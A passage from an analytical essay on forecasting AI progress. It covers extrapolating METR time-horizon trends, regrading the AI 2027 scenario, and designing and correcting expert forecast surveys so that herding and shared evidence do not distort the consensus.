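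The March guess relied on one measurement, February's 12 hours, which had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the best models could already complete nearly all of METR's tasks. The 12-hour figure was probably somewhat above the trend. The comparison with November is rough, because METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks in between.

Forecasters who expected a sudden break from the trend have done worse in at least one year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly good arguments for a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no sudden jump.

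### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario extended several trends at once and assumed that AI would speed them up. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated overall that progress had run at 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these were worse indicators.

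The scenario's accuracy varied widely across measures. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in a chart the group had published, because the chart contained an error. Anyone grading the scenario by that chart would have judged its time-horizon forecast a failure, although the model was about right.

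In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues regraded the scenario and put actual progress at 70% to 90% of its pace. They also tried extrapolating how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. In his version, Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2 times, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and took 20 times as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI than its human programmers. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the speedup would reach 20 times in May 2028.

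This forecast depends heavily on the first input, the current speedup. Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04, which makes the excess 0.04 instead of 1. Reaching 19 then takes 8.9 doublings, which moves the date to the spring of 2030. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

The group's three methods (time horizons, programmers' speedup and revenue) gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Less than three months later, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Four-fifths of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which had a probability of less than 4% in the group's most aggressive August model.

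Lifland and colleagues estimated that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. In February, AI's contribution to software research had been one of the measures behind schedule. Few outsiders had predicted the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected much.

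An event that a model gave a 4% chance may just be bad luck, but it should lower confidence in the model. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure of the August model and thought an acceleration of 1.7 had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. After seeing that acceleration, she should be about 35% sure of the model. She should cut her confidence less if she doubts METR's estimate, which was very uncertain.

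The group then kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. When the group also required an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the model's runs at that stage. Forecasters need at least two observations to estimate a rate of change, since a single surprising one gives only the level at that time.

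### A single jump or a faster trend

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress before then. After a year in which the pace doubles, progress could continue at very different rates. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and made two in the past year. If the extra unit was a one-time gain, Anthropic will make two units over the next two years. If the new pace lasts, it will make four. If the pace keeps doubling every year, it will make twelve.

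Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that the pace of AI progress was likely to keep rising. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better software. If software normally supplies between half and two-thirds of progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty in the estimates.

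Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so Cotra assumed that their labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. If AI already helps that much, better AI should help more. However, the estimate depends on a chain of assumptions checked against self-reports, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

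The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Each company may have sped up once, for the same reason, at different times. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited AI assistants for that speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, and its pace has looked roughly steady since. If so, Anthropic's new pace should last but not rise, which another year of data could test.

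Some of the pace may not last either. Companies rapidly increased the computing power they use for reinforcement learning until it was close to what they use for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. A contribution to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that this source of growth ends once reinforcement learning catches up, and that it will have moved the longer-term trend forward by less than a year.

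#### Pretraining loss

In November, Pachocki (2026) published internal OpenAI data on a different trend in *Perplexity and Intelligence*: the error its models make when predicting unseen text after pretraining. METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models released since 2022, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

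In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) thought METR should have considered a more mundane explanation for the steeper trend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it fixed the problem, it could apply the human research saved up over that time and then use the computing power that had accumulated. The timing fits, because the break in the trend falls close to a model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research arriving at once. If this explanation is right, extending the steep line would wrongly assume that the one-time gain from the backlog will repeat.

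The curve also has measurement problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all of the progress came from later stages of training, which the measure leaves out. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own curve in response, made the same point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

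The break in the loss curve also doesn't appear in two broader measures of capability, the Epoch index and one of METR's. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use long outputs. Until someone confirms an explanation, the loss curve is good evidence that pretraining improved quickly in 2026 but weak evidence about the date of any milestone.

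### Curves that fit the same points

Forecasters who agree on the data must still choose a shape for the curve. The original *AI 2027* forecast gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the time horizon would come faster than the last, even before AI began to speed up research. In 2025 a critic who writes as titotal argued that the data gave almost no support for this choice and that the forecast's results depended on it.

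Three invented curves illustrate the problem. All of them rise from 5 hours to 40 in the past year. On the first, each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. On the second, every doubling takes four months, and on the third, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

| Doublings | 12 months ago | 8 months ago | 4 months ago | Now | In 12 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
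| Slowing | 5 hours | 10.7 | 21.3 | 40 | 201 | 754 |
| Steady | 5 hours | 10.0 | 20.0 | 40 | 320 | 2,560 |
| Speeding up | 5 hours | 9.3 | 18.5 | 40 | 851 | 309,000 |

Over the past year, the slowing and accelerating curves stay within 8% of the steady one, while METR's measurements can be off by a factor of several. Two years ahead, the slowing curve predicts a time horizon of about four and a half months of work, the steady curve more than a year, and the accelerating curve about 150 working years. The accelerating curve reaches infinity eight months later.

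Lifland replied to titotal on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He conceded that the published chart had misrepresented the model, dropped one of the arguments for acceleration, and said that removing acceleration would make superhuman programmers by the end of 2027 much less likely, though still more than 10% likely. But he defended including acceleration. He thought going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would be much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, since a worker who can manage a century-long project has few new skills left to learn. He also thought it was better to guess the size of an important effect than to leave it out for lack of data.

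Both had a point. Including a guess can make a forecast more accurate, but readers should treat the result as a judgement, not a measured trend. Later data haven't settled the dispute. Greenblatt gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110, which looks like steady acceleration. But METR revised its measure in January 2026, and *METR Time Horizons* reports that on the revised measure the doubling time for models since 2024 was already about 3.5 months. By that measure, the pace has hardly changed in two years.

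### What the measure captures

A measure can stay on trend while the thing people care about changes at a different speed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A trend fitted while models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range would overstate later progress. Time horizons grew from 2 hours in August 2025 to about a work week, but this growth took place above that range, so the flaw can't explain it.

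The longest tasks are the least well measured. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the human times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that shift would move a forecast date by about five months, and a change in the doubling time can move it much more.

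The measure also covers only some kinds of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those AI handled at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. If the gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by 20 or 21 months at the four-month doubling rate. Naam found that the gap was growing, which would lengthen the lag.

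METR found a similar gap when it tested judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added open-ended research tasks to the November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so a trend from such tasks may not carry over to choosing a research direction.

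Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found one benchmark, WeirdML, on which progress did not accelerate in 2024, and a single straight line fitted its scores. WeirdML gives models five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. Progress may have stayed steady because companies had not trained models for those conditions. Before extending a trend to a milestone, a forecaster should ask whether the milestone is more like WeirdML or the benchmarks on which progress accelerated.

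### A checklist for extending a trend

1. **Update the starting point.** Use the latest figure and the date on which a model reached it. Check whether a new record sits above the trend.
2. **Convert the forecast into a rate.** Work out the growth or doubling time it implies, and compare that with the past year and the longer record. Anyone who departs from both should give a reason.
3. **Compare the distance ahead with the data behind.** If the forecast reaches further forward than the data reach back, widen the range to allow for error in the slope.
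4. **Look for a ceiling.** For a benchmark, find the share of problems that at least one model has solved, and measure speed in log-odds.
5. **Keep one version of the measure.** If the tasks or the scoring changed, recompute the old figures or start the trend at the change.
6. **List the inputs.** Ask how long spending, computing power and research staff can keep growing. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* drew a simple suggestion from a reader: check whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the time horizon does. If it does, the trend will become too expensive to continue.
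7. **Try several shapes.** Fit a slowing, a steady and an accelerating curve, and publish all three dates. If the conclusion holds for only one of them, say that the forecast rests on that choice.
8. **Look for the change elsewhere.** A break that appears in one company or one measure may be a backlog or a late catch-up. Write down in advance which result next year would count against the new trend.
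9. **Justify the link to the milestone.** State what level of the measure would amount to the milestone, and how far real work has lagged behind the measure so far.

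## Collecting forecasts that stay independent

Tests on old forecasts often can't separate herding from noise, deference and shared evidence. The organizers of a new survey can prevent some of that confusion. They have to decide whether forecasters see the consensus before answering, whether to publish forecasters' names, how to reward them, and how to settle questions that no data will answer.

### Showing or hiding the consensus

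The best field evidence comes from Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' earnings. Users could open a page showing the current consensus and everyone else's forecasts. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used the site's logs to see who had viewed this page before forecasting. Users who viewed it made more accurate forecasts, but the consensus was less accurate when more users viewed it. The consensus may have been less accurate only because users who view the page know less, so Da and Huang persuaded the company to run an experiment.

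In 2015 Estimize hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen stocks. Da and Huang matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see the other forecasts. The average of the blind forecasts was closer to the actual earnings than the average of the matched forecasts for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. If hiding the forecasts made no difference, the blind average would be closer at least 62 times with a probability of about 2%. Da and Huang report a probability below 0.01%, which is too low to come from this count alone.

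The blind forecasts were individually worse, by about 0.2 cents a share. A crowd can improve while its members get worse because of an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people forecast that a milestone will arrive in 2028, 2034 and 2040, and it arrives in 2030. The average forecast, 2034, has a squared error of 16, which equals the individuals' average squared error of 40 minus the forecasts' variance of 24. If all three see the average and move halfway toward it, their forecasts become 2031, 2034 and 2037. The individuals' average squared error falls to 22 and the variance falls to 6, so the squared error of the average is still 16. Two of the forecasts are now more accurate and the third is unchanged, but the average is no more accurate, and the range of forecasts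 no longer includes 2030.

The average gets worse when people answer one after another, as they do on Estimize. Suppose ten forecasters have equally good signals, and each publishes a figure halfway between her own signal and the average so far. The first signal then gets 35% of the weight in the final average instead of 10%, because every later forecaster partly repeats it. The final average is only as accurate as an average of 5.7 independent forecasts.

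What Da and Huang call herding is mostly deference as defined here. Even users who could see the page overshot the result by about 0.56 cents for each cent between their forecast and the consensus. Their individual forecasts would have been more accurate if they had leaned on the consensus more, but the leaning they did made the average less accurate. Hiding the consensus is therefore useful even when every forecaster is honest.

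The benefit of hiding other people's forecasts may be small. In a pilot with 13 stocks, blind users saw the other forecasts right after making their own and could then revise. The blind average significantly beat the revised average ten times and lost twice, but the wins and the losses each totaled 3.2 cents a share. Estimize hid the consensus from all users from November 2015. Its consensus beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiment and 64% of the time afterward. For stocks with more than 30 forecasts, the improvement was about four percentage points and not statistically significant. The company changed the site for everyone at once, so other improvements may have contributed.

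#### When people answer together

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006. Students in groups of 12 answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or no information about the others' answers. The researchers paid them for accuracy, not for agreement, so they had no financial reason to herd.

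When students saw other people's answers, the spread of their own answers narrowed greatly, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The correct answer often ended up near the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident but no more accurate. An outsider who saw only the final answers would therefore have trusted them too much.

The group's error did fall slightly, especially among students who saw the average, but Lorenz and colleagues trace this to the skew of the answers. Most first guesses were too low, but a few enormous ones pulled the simple average 59% to 1,357% too high. Students who moved toward that average therefore raised their guesses, which was the right direction. Forecast dates for AI milestones have a similar long tail, so organizers who show a consensus should show the median.

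Other researchers have found that social influence helps, and *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes the continuing debate. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) let people revise numerical estimates after seeing the estimates of their network neighbors. When everyone had equal influence, the group's average became more accurate, because people who were further from the truth tended to revise more. When one person was at the center of the network, the group moved toward that person's estimate, and its error was more likely to grow.

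In the example of three forecasters, if the one who said 2028 keeps that forecast and the others move halfway to the average, the new average is 2033, a year closer to the truth. If instead the one who said 2040 is famous and the others move halfway toward that date, the new average is 2037, three years further from the truth.

Showing forecasters the consensus is most likely to help when many people have equal influence and those who know more stick to their forecasts. Public discussion of AI timelines doesn't seem to fit this description, since Clarke's survey found that people mostly defer to a handful of names. Fame also isn't a reliable sign of accuracy. Da and Huang found that the Estimize users whose forecasts others viewed most were no more accurate than the rest, yet later forecasts moved toward theirs. Someone who wants one good personal estimate should look at the consensus, but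 organizers who want to know how much separate evidence a group has should collect answers before anyone sees the consensus.

Metaculus mixes the two approaches when it hides the crowd's forecast until ten people have answered, as in its mpox project, so only those first ten answers are free of the crowd's influence. LEAP is closer to the blind design. Its FrontierMath question, for example, included the best score so far, 19%, but no forecasts by other people. Panelists who answer a repeated question may still have read the published results of the earlier round.

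### Publishing names

Named forecasters have a reputation to protect, which can push them toward the consensus or away from it. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were less spread out in a named survey of economists than in an anonymous one, and the overshoot test could help to explain why. If S were below one-half for the named forecasts and equal to one-half for the anonymous ones, naming would be the more likely cause.

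Knowing that others will see their answers may influence forecasters even when the answers are anonymous. The Zurich students sat in separate cubicles and the researchers promised them anonymity, but their first answers still seemed to be closer together when they knew others would see them, mainly on the crime questions. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students felt uneasy about being far from the rest. The students could not yet know the consensus, so they would have had to move toward what they imagined it to be.

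Organizers could promise to publish names only once a question resolves, but forecasters would still have a reputational motive to adjust their answers, because in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model the audience judges them after the outcome is known. Promising permanent confidentiality removes more of this pressure. Organizers can still use a private identity number to pay people and link their answers over time. They can also publish forecasters' reasons without names, as Murphy and colleagues do for LEAP panelists.

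Confidentiality prevents readers from checking a forecaster's record or seeing who employs her. Publishing each person's job category and past accuracy under an ID number would restore some of that information, as long as the categories are too broad to identify anyone.

### Scoring the answers

Most surveys pay a flat fee for taking part, if they pay at all, so forecasters have no financial incentive to be accurate. LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year for about twelve surveys and adds prizes for accuracy. The prizes use proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

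Rewards for accuracy seem to help. In an experiment with ten short-term questions, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021) told one group that the five most accurate people would each win $100, and a second group that five winners would be drawn at random. The typical error in the first group was about a fifth of a standard deviation smaller, and its members spent four minutes longer on the survey.

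How forecasters are rewarded affects what they publish. In the running example, the consensus is 2036 and a forecaster's honest forecast is 2033. The table shows which date she would do best to publish under several reward schemes.

| Reward | Date that pays best |
|---|---|
| Flat fee | Any date |
| Payment that falls with her squared error | 2033 |
| One prize for the closest of many forecasters | About 2032.3 |
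| Fixed payment for beating the consensus | Just before 2036 |
| Payment for how much smaller her squared error is than the consensus's | 2033 |

A fixed payment for beating the consensus encourages forecasters to stay as close to the consensus as they can, even though it seems to reward independence. Suppose the consensus date for a milestone is 2036 and a forecaster's own estimate is 2033. If she publishes 2033, she beats the consensus only if the milestone arrives before the middle of 2034, which she thinks is 64% likely. If she publishes a date just before 2036, she wins if the milestone arrives any time before 2036, which she thinks is 76% likely.

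Paying a forecaster for the margin by which she beats the consensus gives her no reason to shift her date away from her best estimate, because she can't change the consensus's error. It also pays nothing for copying the consensus, whereas an ordinary accuracy score rewards a copier for the consensus's accuracy. But the payment must rise in proportion to the margin. Estimize instead uses a steeply rising scale to award points for beating Wall Street's forecast and deduct them for doing worse, and its users on average gave their own information too much weight. The company keeps the exact formula secret, which makes the scoring harder to game.

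#### Awarding a single prize honestly

Organizers with money for only one prize can award it by lottery. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, designed contests that encourage honest forecasts by making the chance of winning depend on accuracy scores. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event is 70% likely, and each gets a score of 1 minus her Brier score. If the higher score wins, as on a leaderboard, one forecaster can improve her chances by answering 100% when the other answers 70%. The lottery instead sets her chance of winning at one-half plus half the difference between her score and the other's. Answering 70% then gives her a 50% chance, and answering 100% gives her 45.5%.

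Percentile forecasts need their own scoring rule. For a 25th percentile, a sound rule adds 0.75 penalty points for each year the event comes before the forecast date and 0.25 for each year it comes after. A forecaster then gets the best expected score by naming the date by which she thinks the event has a 25% chance of happening. Karger and colleagues used the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome for one of their two accuracy measures. That rule penalizes people for reporting uncertainty, because they get the best expected score by entering the same number for every percentile.

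If forecasters can see the consensus, even a perfect measure of accuracy rewards the kind of deference that made Estimize's average worse. Scoring the answers they gave before they saw the consensus avoids this.

### Settling questions that have no checkable answer

Organizers can't score a forecast's accuracy until they know the outcome, and some of the most important AI questions may never have an undisputed one. LEAP's first round described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. People could easily disagree about which had happened, so the organizers asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.

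The average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which Murphy and colleagues at first reported as probabilities. A footnote described the question in a third way, as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

#### The objection

Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her expected share is 35%, which is her best answer under a squared-error score, the kind the panel used. Under an absolute-error score, her best answer would be 20%. If she misread the question as asking for the probability of rapid progress, she would answer 23%.

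Working backward from a forecast to a panelist's own belief is just as hard. If a panelist expected her colleagues to vote this way and gave 23% as her best answer under the squared-error score, she would think rapid progress was only about 5% likely. A superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question, and others probably did too. The question came with several pages of scenario descriptions and no reminder at the end of what panelists had to estimate.

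Another complaint was that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that panelists could not choose a slower one. One of the researchers replied that "best matching" covered slower outcomes. Some panelists instead thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

#### The defense

The researchers accepted the objection to their wording but defended the question. They can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward accurate answers, which they couldn't do if they only asked people what they believed. They also argued that a panel's collective verdict is more trustworthy than one member's. A panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what the others will say.

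By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the answers correctly, but it doesn't show how likely rapid progress is, which is what most readers care about.

The same panel also resolves the AGI question that the Forecasting Research Institute asked in Wave 8. Panelists gave a probability and a date for majority agreement, so nobody has to convert a share of votes into a probability. But their median of 2050 is for the date of agreement, which could come years after the first system that meets the definition. The question runs until 2100, while the institute has planned the surveys for at least three years, so panelists also have to guess who will be voting.

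#### Does predicting other people reward honesty?

The researchers cited experimental support for rewarding predictions of other people's judgement. In reciprocal scoring, each forecaster predicts the median forecast of a separate group. Karger and colleagues explain the logic with three people who must forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and who win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all win by answering zero without doing any work. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer, the others have to do it too.

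In the experiment with ten questions, a third group of 428 people tried to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. Their typical error was almost identical to that of the group rewarded for matching the actual outcomes, and clearly smaller than that of the group with random prizes. This shows that the method can motivate people, but the questions were an easy test of it. They covered matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. Everyone could look up much the same data, so forecasters had little private information, and ignoring it would do little harm to their accuracy.

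AI forecasters may have more to lose. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the average forecast of the others. They find that she reports honestly, but they assume that the forecasters share no public information at the start. Suppose instead that there is a public consensus, that an honest forecaster would give her own signal a weight of h, and that a fraction a of her reward depends on matching the others. If everyone faces the same reward, her best weight is

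(1 − a)h / (1 − ah)

With no public information, h and the weight are both 1, which is their result. In the running example, h is one-half, and the weight falls as matching becomes more important.

| Share of reward for matching others | Weight on her own signal | Published date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 2033.0 |
| Half | 0.33 | 2034.0 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.09 | 2035.5 |
| All | 0 | 2036.0 |

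A forecaster who is rewarded for matching the other forecasters gives her own signal less weight, because they have all seen the consensus but not her signal. The reward therefore encourages herding, and larger prizes would make it worse.

Karger and colleagues recognize that a forecaster would leave out information she thinks the other group doesn't have. They propose using large teams that share what they find. If each person has a 10% chance of discovering an obscure article, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time. This works for articles but not for an employee's knowledge of an unreleased AI model, which the other team has almost no chance of finding.

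When forecasters are rewarded for matching other people's answers, it also matters whose answers they must match. If those people are rewarded for the truth, and are so well informed that they give their own signals a weight of 0.9, the forecaster's best answer is about 2033.3, close to honest. LEAP's scenario question has a similar advantage, because panelists will vote in 2030 after seeing what AI can do. Rewarding people for guessing what colleagues think today about 2050 is riskier, partly because people misjudge their colleagues. In Caviola and Saad's survey, AI specialists guessed their group's median at 32% when it was 50%, and a reward for matching would have pulled their answers toward 32%.

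#### How to test it

A laboratory test could directly measure how rewarding agreement distorts forecasts. Researchers would give each participant two equally reliable clues about a hidden number, one shared with everyone and one private. They would reward half of the participants for being close to the number and the other half for being close to the median of one another's answers. Honest participants would weight the two clues equally. If those rewarded for agreement give the private clue much less weight, the reward causes herding.

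LEAP could reward a random half of its panel for accuracy and the other half for predicting the panel's median, using real AI questions that resolve within a year. For the scenarios, critics suggested asking panelists directly for the chance of each one and then asking how the panel will vote. Only the second answer can be scored, but the first records what the panelist believes. If her two answers differ, she expects her colleagues to disagree with her.

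### A protocol for the survey

1. **Collect a private first answer.** Have everyone answer within the same few days, before seeing anyone else's forecast. Give historical figures as background. Ask for a probability by a fixed date as well as percentiles for the date itself, and promise permanent confidentiality.
2. **Ask for reasons and sources.** Have each person list the evidence that moved her most and anyone whose view she adopted. Ask her to guess the group's median too. If most of the panel names the same report, readers should know.
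3. **Show the consensus.** Display the median and the middle half of the first answers, without names. Leave it out for a random part of the panel, so that ordinary second thoughts don't pass for influence.
4. **Ask for a second answer.** Let people change their forecast or keep it, and ask what changed their mind. A persuasive argument and a wish to be nearer the median are different reasons.
5. **Keep both answers.** Store them with their dates and score them separately, in proportion to accuracy. Publish the two medians and the two spreads side by side.

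## Correcting forecasts already collected

Researchers can adjust published AI forecasts to undo some of the distortion, even though they can't go back and hide the consensus from the forecasters. Each adjustment requires estimating something, such as how much weight forecasters gave their own evidence, and a bad estimate can make the result less accurate than a plain average of the forecasts.

### Double counting of public information

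Even when every forecaster is honest, the average leans too far toward what everybody already knew. Suppose the consensus is 2036 and 20 forecasters each have an independent private signal as precise as that consensus. The signals average 2030. Each honest forecaster moves halfway, so the forecasts average 2033. Someone who could see all 20 signals would count the old consensus only once, as one more piece of evidence worth the same as a single signal:

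(20 × 2030 + 2036) / 21 = 2030.3

Averaging the forecasts gives the consensus half the weight, although the combined evidence justifies a weight of only 1/21.

Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, showed that the current average of stock analysts' earnings forecasts becomes a better summary if you add a positive multiple of its latest change. In the example, the average has moved three years earlier, from 2036 to 2033. Moving it another 2.7 years earlier, which is 0.9 times that change, gives 2030.3.

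Adding forecasters does not shrink the bias from shared information, as Rilling (2024) points out in *Neutral Pivoting*. A thousand forecasters would still average 2033, though their combined signals would put the date very close to 2030.

Medians, which most AI surveys report, can lose private information. Suppose only 6 of the 20 forecasters have a private signal, and the other 14 repeat the consensus. The mean is 2035.1, but the median stays at the consensus, 2036. Rilling compared ways of combining answers from 12 experiments, and the median had a larger error than the mean in ten of them. But a few dates centuries away can distort a mean, so averaging the logarithms of the waiting times is safer for AI timelines.

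### Recovering the private signals

If forecasters are honest and give their own signals a weight of w, a researcher can work backward from each forecast to the signal behind it:

private signal = (forecast − (1 − w) × m) / w

Here m is the public expectation, 2036 in the example. A forecast of 2033 with a weight of one-half gives a signal of 2030. The researcher then averages the signals and combines that average with the public expectation, counted once.

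The result is very sensitive to w. If the researcher wrongly assumes a weight of one-sixth, the forecast of 2033 implies a signal of 2018, which is in the past, so she can tell that something is wrong. If she assumes five-sixths, she gets 2032.4, which is also wrong but looks reasonable.

Forecasters' ranges can help to estimate w. An honest forecaster's uncertainty shrinks as her private information improves, so

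w = 1 − (variance of her forecast) / (variance of the public expectation)

If the public expectation has a standard deviation of six years and hers is 4.2, the variances are 36 and about 18, and w is one-half. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* makes the more general point that infinitely many combinations of private information and herding fit the data equally well when each expert gives a single date, but at most two do when the experts give full distributions. The percentiles that LEAP collects are therefore much more useful than single dates. They can still mislead, because an overconfident forecaster gives too narrow a range and so seems better informed than she is.

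When forecasters have seen someone else's figure, a control group that hasn't seen it can help estimate what they would have forecast on their own. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, ran an eight-month tournament on geopolitical questions in which only some participants could see a statistical model's forecast. They treated each forecast as a weighted average of the person's own belief and the displayed figure, and used the control group to infer that belief. On average, people gave their own beliefs a weight of 0.86.

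The same algebra can remove the influence of a displayed consensus. If a forecaster who gives her own view a weight of 0.86 saw 2036 and published 2033, she would otherwise have said about 2032.5. But that weight comes from geopolitical forecasters responding to a machine's forecast, and AI forecasters may respond differently to their colleagues' consensus. To estimate the weight for AI forecasters, a researcher needs a control group from the same survey, or answers that people gave before they saw the consensus.

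#### Overlapping evidence

The pooled date of 2030.3 assumes that the 20 signals have unrelated errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the earlier formula for people answering the same question gives n signals an effective sample size of

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 signals are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and the pooled date becomes

(1.9 × 2030 + 2036) / 2.9 = 2032.1

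Even a correlation of 0.1 between 20 signals makes them equivalent to only about seven independent ones. If all 20 forecasters read the same document and learned nothing else, they share one signal, and the best estimate is the plain average of 2033. The correction is largest when forecasters investigated separately and zero when they all responded to one report, as many did in November 2026.

#### Exaggerated reports

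The formula also assumes that the forecasters published what they believed. The table shows the results if the researcher assumes an honest weight of one-half but the 20 forecasters used a different weight. Their signals are independent and average 2030, so the right answer is 2030.3 in every row.

| Weight forecasters actually used | Published average | "Corrected" date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (herding) | 2034.5 | 2033.1 |
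| 0.50 (honest) | 2033.0 | 2030.3 |
| 0.62 (exaggerating to win a contest) | 2032.3 | 2028.9 |
| 0.75 (exaggerating more) | 2031.5 | 2027.4 |

The correction improves herders' forecasts but is too small. It overshoots for people competing for a prize, but the result is still closer to the true date than the published average. Once the weight is above about 0.66, the corrected date is less accurate than the published average. In the last row, the published average is 1.2 years too late and the corrected date is 2.9 years too early.

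Researchers must therefore test for herding and exaggeration before correcting any forecasts. If the overshoot test shows exaggeration, they should correct less or not at all. Noise makes this decision harder because it also raises the test statistic. But noise that is unrelated across forecasters mostly cancels in an average, so it isn't a reason to leave the average uncorrected.

### Using forecasters' guesses about one another

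Some methods ask respondents one extra question so that w doesn't have to be known in advance. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019), respondents give their own estimate and also guess the average of everyone else's. The gap between the two shows whether private information favors a higher or lower estimate.

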